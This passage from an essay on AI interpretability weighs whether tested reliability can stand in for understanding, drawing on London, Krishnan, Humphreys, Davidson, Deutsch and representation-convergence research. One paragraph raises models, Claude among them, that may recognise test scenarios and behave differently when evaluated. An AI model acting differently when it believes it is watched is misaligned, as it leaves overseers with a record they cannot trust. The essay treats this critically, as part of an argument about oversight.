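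London wants regulators to approve a black-box AI system only for particular tasks, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would have to compare it with usual care in trials and keep checking it after hospitals started using it.

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) denies that there is a "black box problem" at all, according to Pedeferri (2021). People don't agree on what "interpretable" means, and they mostly want interpretability for something else, such as fairness, which they may be able to get in another way. For example, a regulator who suspects a bank's program of discriminating against women could send it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Looking inside the program might not help. Krishnan compares a causal account of a network's output to asking someone why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons were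 firing.

Relying on things we don't understand is also normal. *Trust in AI* (2022) mentions heart patients who check their pulse by hand after getting a pacemaker but gradually learn to trust the device, and people who bet on chess experts because of their past results, even though they can't follow the experts' thinking. Most of what anyone knows about physics or history rests on other people's word. If a machine has a better record than the experts, it seems odd to trust it less.

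### When a good record is enough

The examples of trust show that most people don't need to understand a thing they rely on, but somebody may still need to. Other chess experts can follow a chess expert's thinking, and engineers know how a pacemaker works. A patient who trusts a pacemaker also trusts that somebody could find the fault if it failed, but nobody could do the same for some machine results.

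Drugs are also an imperfect comparison for AI systems that can recognise a test, because aspirin works the same way whether or not anyone is running a trial. Descriptions of Claude's activations have included suspicions that a scenario was artificial. A model that behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested could build up a good record that is little help in predicting what it will do elsewhere.

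A further reply accepts London's concern for patients and turns his phrase against him. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* argues that preferring the more accurate black box may itself be a lethal prejudice, because the benefit to patients depends on what doctors and patients do with its advice. Suppose doctors working alone are right 80% of the time. An opaque program is right 95% of the time, but doctors follow it in only half of their cases. A program they understand is right 92% of the time, and they follow it in nine cases out of ten. If the choice to follow the program has nothing to do with whether it is right, the results are

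opaque program: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5%

understandable program: 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.8%

The less accurate program leads to better decisions. But this depends entirely on how doctors behave, which the kind of trial London recommends could measure. If doctors learned to follow the opaque program whenever they should, this reason for wanting an understandable one would disappear.

A simple model may sometimes be as accurate as a complicated one, and then London's objection to using the simple one doesn't apply. Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should use models that are interpretable from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. This is practical for a loan formula, but nobody has a short, readable model that can do what Claude does.

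Krishnan's argument is strongest where people want something they can test from outside. A regulator could use the paired applications to find out whether the bank's program discriminates, but Ana couldn't use them to find out why it refused her, which she needs to know to contest the decision. For a mathematician who wants to know why a theorem is true, understanding is the goal itself, so nothing can replace it. Krishnan says she hasn't made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability.

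Tested reliability is therefore enough for some uses and not others.

| Use | Is tested reliability enough? |
|---|---|
| Reading scans, when later tests confirm or correct the diagnosis | Yes, for patients and equipment like those in the trial |
| Using the limit on prime counts that follows from the Riemann hypothesis | Yes, because several checkers have confirmed the proof |
| Deciding on Ana's loan | Perhaps for the bank, which cares about its average losses, but not for Ana, whose own file may be wrong |
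| Repairing a program or extending a proof | Only if a machine can reliably do that too |
| Overseeing a model that may recognise tests | Not by itself |
| Deciding what a system should aim at | No, because a test of reliability needs an aim to measure success against |

A good track record is most convincing when there are many similar cases, the results soon become clear, no single mistake is disastrous, and everyone agrees on what counts as success. Reading scans can meet all these conditions, but a decision to let one AI system design its successor may meet none.

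It makes sense, then, to treat comprehensibility as a separate standard and require it only for particular uses. Requiring it everywhere would needlessly deprive patients of accurate tools. But even an accurate system should be comprehensible to people who have to contest, repair or build on what it does.

### Not yet, too long, or never

Requiring reasoning to be comprehensible would be pointless if people could never understand it. But people who call reasoning incomprehensible may mean only that nobody has understood it yet, or that it is too long for one person but might be understood by a group that divided the work. The strongest claim is that people could never understand it, however much time and help they had.

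AlphaZero's chess is an example of reasoning that people had not yet understood. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that four grandmasters improved after studying positions that illustrated AlphaZero's ideas. They had a fixed amount of time, so the result doesn't show how much more they could have learned.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys seems to argue that there is a permanent limit to what people can follow. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if they don't know all the elements of it that matter for justifying the result. The process is *essentially* opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible to know all those elements. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to people, because the calculations are too fast and complex for any person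 or group to reproduce.

This does show that people can't follow every step of a weather simulation, but following every step is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Someone can grasp how a network adds on a 113-hour clock without looking at all 12,769 sums. And as the physicist Steven Weinberg pointed out in a passage that Humphreys quotes, a complete record of every molecule in a glass of water would be a mountain of computer tape. Nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature in it without already having those concepts.

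Humphreys also accepts that opacity can go away. If mathematicians found an exact formula for something people can now only simulate, they could see how the model led to its predictions. His argument therefore applies to calculations too long for people to follow, but it doesn't show that people could never understand the results.

Logic provides a stronger argument about length. Suppose there were a rule L, which a computer could calculate, such that every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most L(n) symbols. A computer could then find out whether any statement was provable. It would go through every possible proof up to that length, check each one, and answer "no" if none worked. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer this question for every statement in ordinary mathematics. So there is no such rule, and even

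L(n) = 10<sup>10<sup>n</sup></sup>

is too small for some statements. Some fairly short statements must therefore have proofs, but none short enough for anyone to write down.

Machines couldn't write those proofs down either, so the relevant cases are proofs that a machine can write but a person can't read. Someone who read one line a second, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would read 288 million lines in a forty-year career. A computer could produce a longer proof than that, and a shorter one may not exist.

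People may still be able to understand a great deal. The result about length assumes a fixed set of axioms, and Kurt Gödel noted in 1936 that stronger axioms can make some proofs enormously shorter. A long proof may also have a short explanation, as the proof of the four-colour theorem does. Some proofs may have no such explanation, and people could then do little more than trust the checker. But nobody has shown this for any of the recent machine proofs, and a far shorter version of the Riemann proof appeared within days.

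### Whether anything could be closed to us

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Donald Davidson (1974) argued that we can't make sense of the idea of a language that nobody could translate into ours. He was replying to philosophers who thought that people in different cultures or scientific traditions might have concepts that don't correspond at all.

Davidson argues that to treat sounds or marks as a language, we have to suppose that the speaker has beliefs and intentions, and that we can't say what any complicated belief is unless we can translate the words that express it. He rejects the objection that an alien language could be full of true sentences we couldn't translate, because he thinks we don't understand what it means for a foreign sentence to be true apart from translation. We can say that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, but only because we know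 what the German means.

Davidson accepts that translation can fail in small ways. A word in one language may have no match in another, and we can explain the mismatch because so much else does match. But we find these mismatches by assuming that the speakers are right about most things. Without this assumption, we couldn't tell a strange concept from a false belief or a mistake in our translation.

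Davidson's argument is a good reason to doubt any claim that AI agents have developed a wholly untranslatable language. The agents' shorthand doesn't support such a claim, since the best-documented examples started as English. But the argument applies much less to the rest of machine reasoning. A network's activations aren't speech, and they can produce the right answer whether or not the network believes anything. The argument also doesn't limit how long a translation can be, so a symbol that took a thousand pages of English to translate would count as translatable, even though it would be of no use to most readers.

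*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes a broader claim from the physicist David Deutsch's 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch is answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can make up for it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If Rees means that we can't understand some things for another reason, Deutsch says, Rees is claiming that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch regards as an appeal to the supernatural.

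Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* argues that Rees's view is more scientific than Deutsch's. Evolution shaped our brains for reproduction, not for understanding black holes, so it would be surprising if our brains had no limits. The article adds that physicists accept quantum mechanics because it predicts so well, and that few share the interpretation that makes it perfectly clear to Deutsch.

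Two commenters on the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* point out a weakness in the comparison with pencil and paper. One says that with an infinite notebook and infinite time, they could probably calculate a certain gigantic number by following the rules, but that this has little to do with understanding the result. The other imagines teaching a kindergartner to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, who could then perform every operation and still have no idea what it was for.

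These replies seem right, because a computer can extend what people can calculate without extending what they understand. Deutsch's argument is still a good one against the idea that, for some mysterious reason, people can never understand whole subjects. But it doesn't show that one person, with a limited memory and a few decades to learn, can understand everything a machine works out.

### Whether machines and people form similar concepts

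If machines form much the same concepts as people, a lot of their reasoning should become understandable once someone finds the right words. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives some reason for hope. According to the hypothesis, networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text.

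*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the evidence for convergence came from how similarity was measured. Larger networks can score as more alike even when they have nothing in common, partly because researchers compare many pairs of layers and report the best match. The paper corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that one network's "dog" might be paired with another's "teapot", and counting only the similarity that exceeded what shuffling produced. The apparent convergence in the networks' overall arrangement of items then largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

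You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, think the agreement extends further. They joined all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links, like a road system that connects every town with as little road as possible. More capable networks had more of these links in common, but the lengths of the links matched much less. So networks seem to converge on which items are related, across the whole collection.

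This doesn't prove that they share concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that such measures can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a neuron responds to cats and to the fronts of cars, the correlation alone doesn't show whether it represents "cat or car" or a shape that both have. Shared concepts wouldn't guarantee shared reasoning either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models were very similar before they reached a decision (0.875 on a common measure) but much less similar afterwards (0.274).

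Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence about people in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. For each of 162 vision models, they found 50 dimensions that describe how the model groups pictures of objects. They then showed people the pictures that scored highest on a sample of these dimensions. People could find no clear pattern in 78% of the dimensions that models shared least and 4% of those that models shared most. Yet the least shared dimensions contributed just as much as the most shared ones to how a model grouped the pictures, so someone who studied only the dimensions that made sense would miss a good deal of what the model was doing.

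Networks and people also give different weight to the concepts they share. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and an image-recognition network chose the odd one out of three objects. People relied mainly on what the objects were, while the network relied more on how they looked. Language models, by contrast, are weaker at judging how things look. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), a model's concepts correctly predicted 52% of human similarity judgements, against a ceiling of about 68% set by how often people agreed with each other. The model failed most often when people were judging by colour.

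*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found many human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, which trained without any human games. This is evidence that networks can learn human concepts without learning from human data.

The evidence suggests that people could learn many machine concepts that they don't yet understand, though it doesn't show that they could learn all of them. The people who saw no pattern in a set of pictures had no explanation of it, so their failure isn't evidence that the pattern is beyond human understanding.

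### Trusting an AI to explain

Better AI explainers could close much of the remaining gap. An explainer could try a dozen approaches, find out what a reader already knows and answer questions as long as the reader liked. It couldn't give a short explanation where none exists, but it might find many that people would miss.

Davidson imagines that we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and that a Saturnian offers to translate Plutonian for us. He asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating. We might start to wonder whether we had understood Saturnian correctly. An AI that offers to explain another machine's reasoning raises a similar doubt, because its fluent English is no evidence that it is describing that reasoning.

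How much this matters depends on what the AI is explaining. Rudin distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works. If an AI explains why a theorem is true, a mathematician can check the argument instead of trusting the AI. But a loan applicant can't use reasoning alone to check an AI's explanation of why another model refused the loan.

To trust an explanation of a model, a person would need evidence from cases where researchers already knew the answer. For example, researchers could plant a false step in a model's working and see whether the explainer reported it. They should also include cases where the right response is "I don't know", and compare explainers that different teams built in different ways. The person would also need some reason to think that the test cases resembled their own.

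This is tested reliability again, applied to the explainer. People don't have to understand how the explainer works, just as they don't have to understand a good teacher's brain, so they don't need another AI to explain it. But they do have to try using what they have learned without the explainer's help. Someone who has to ask the AI again whenever the question changes doesn't yet understand the result, even though the AI is a useful adviser.
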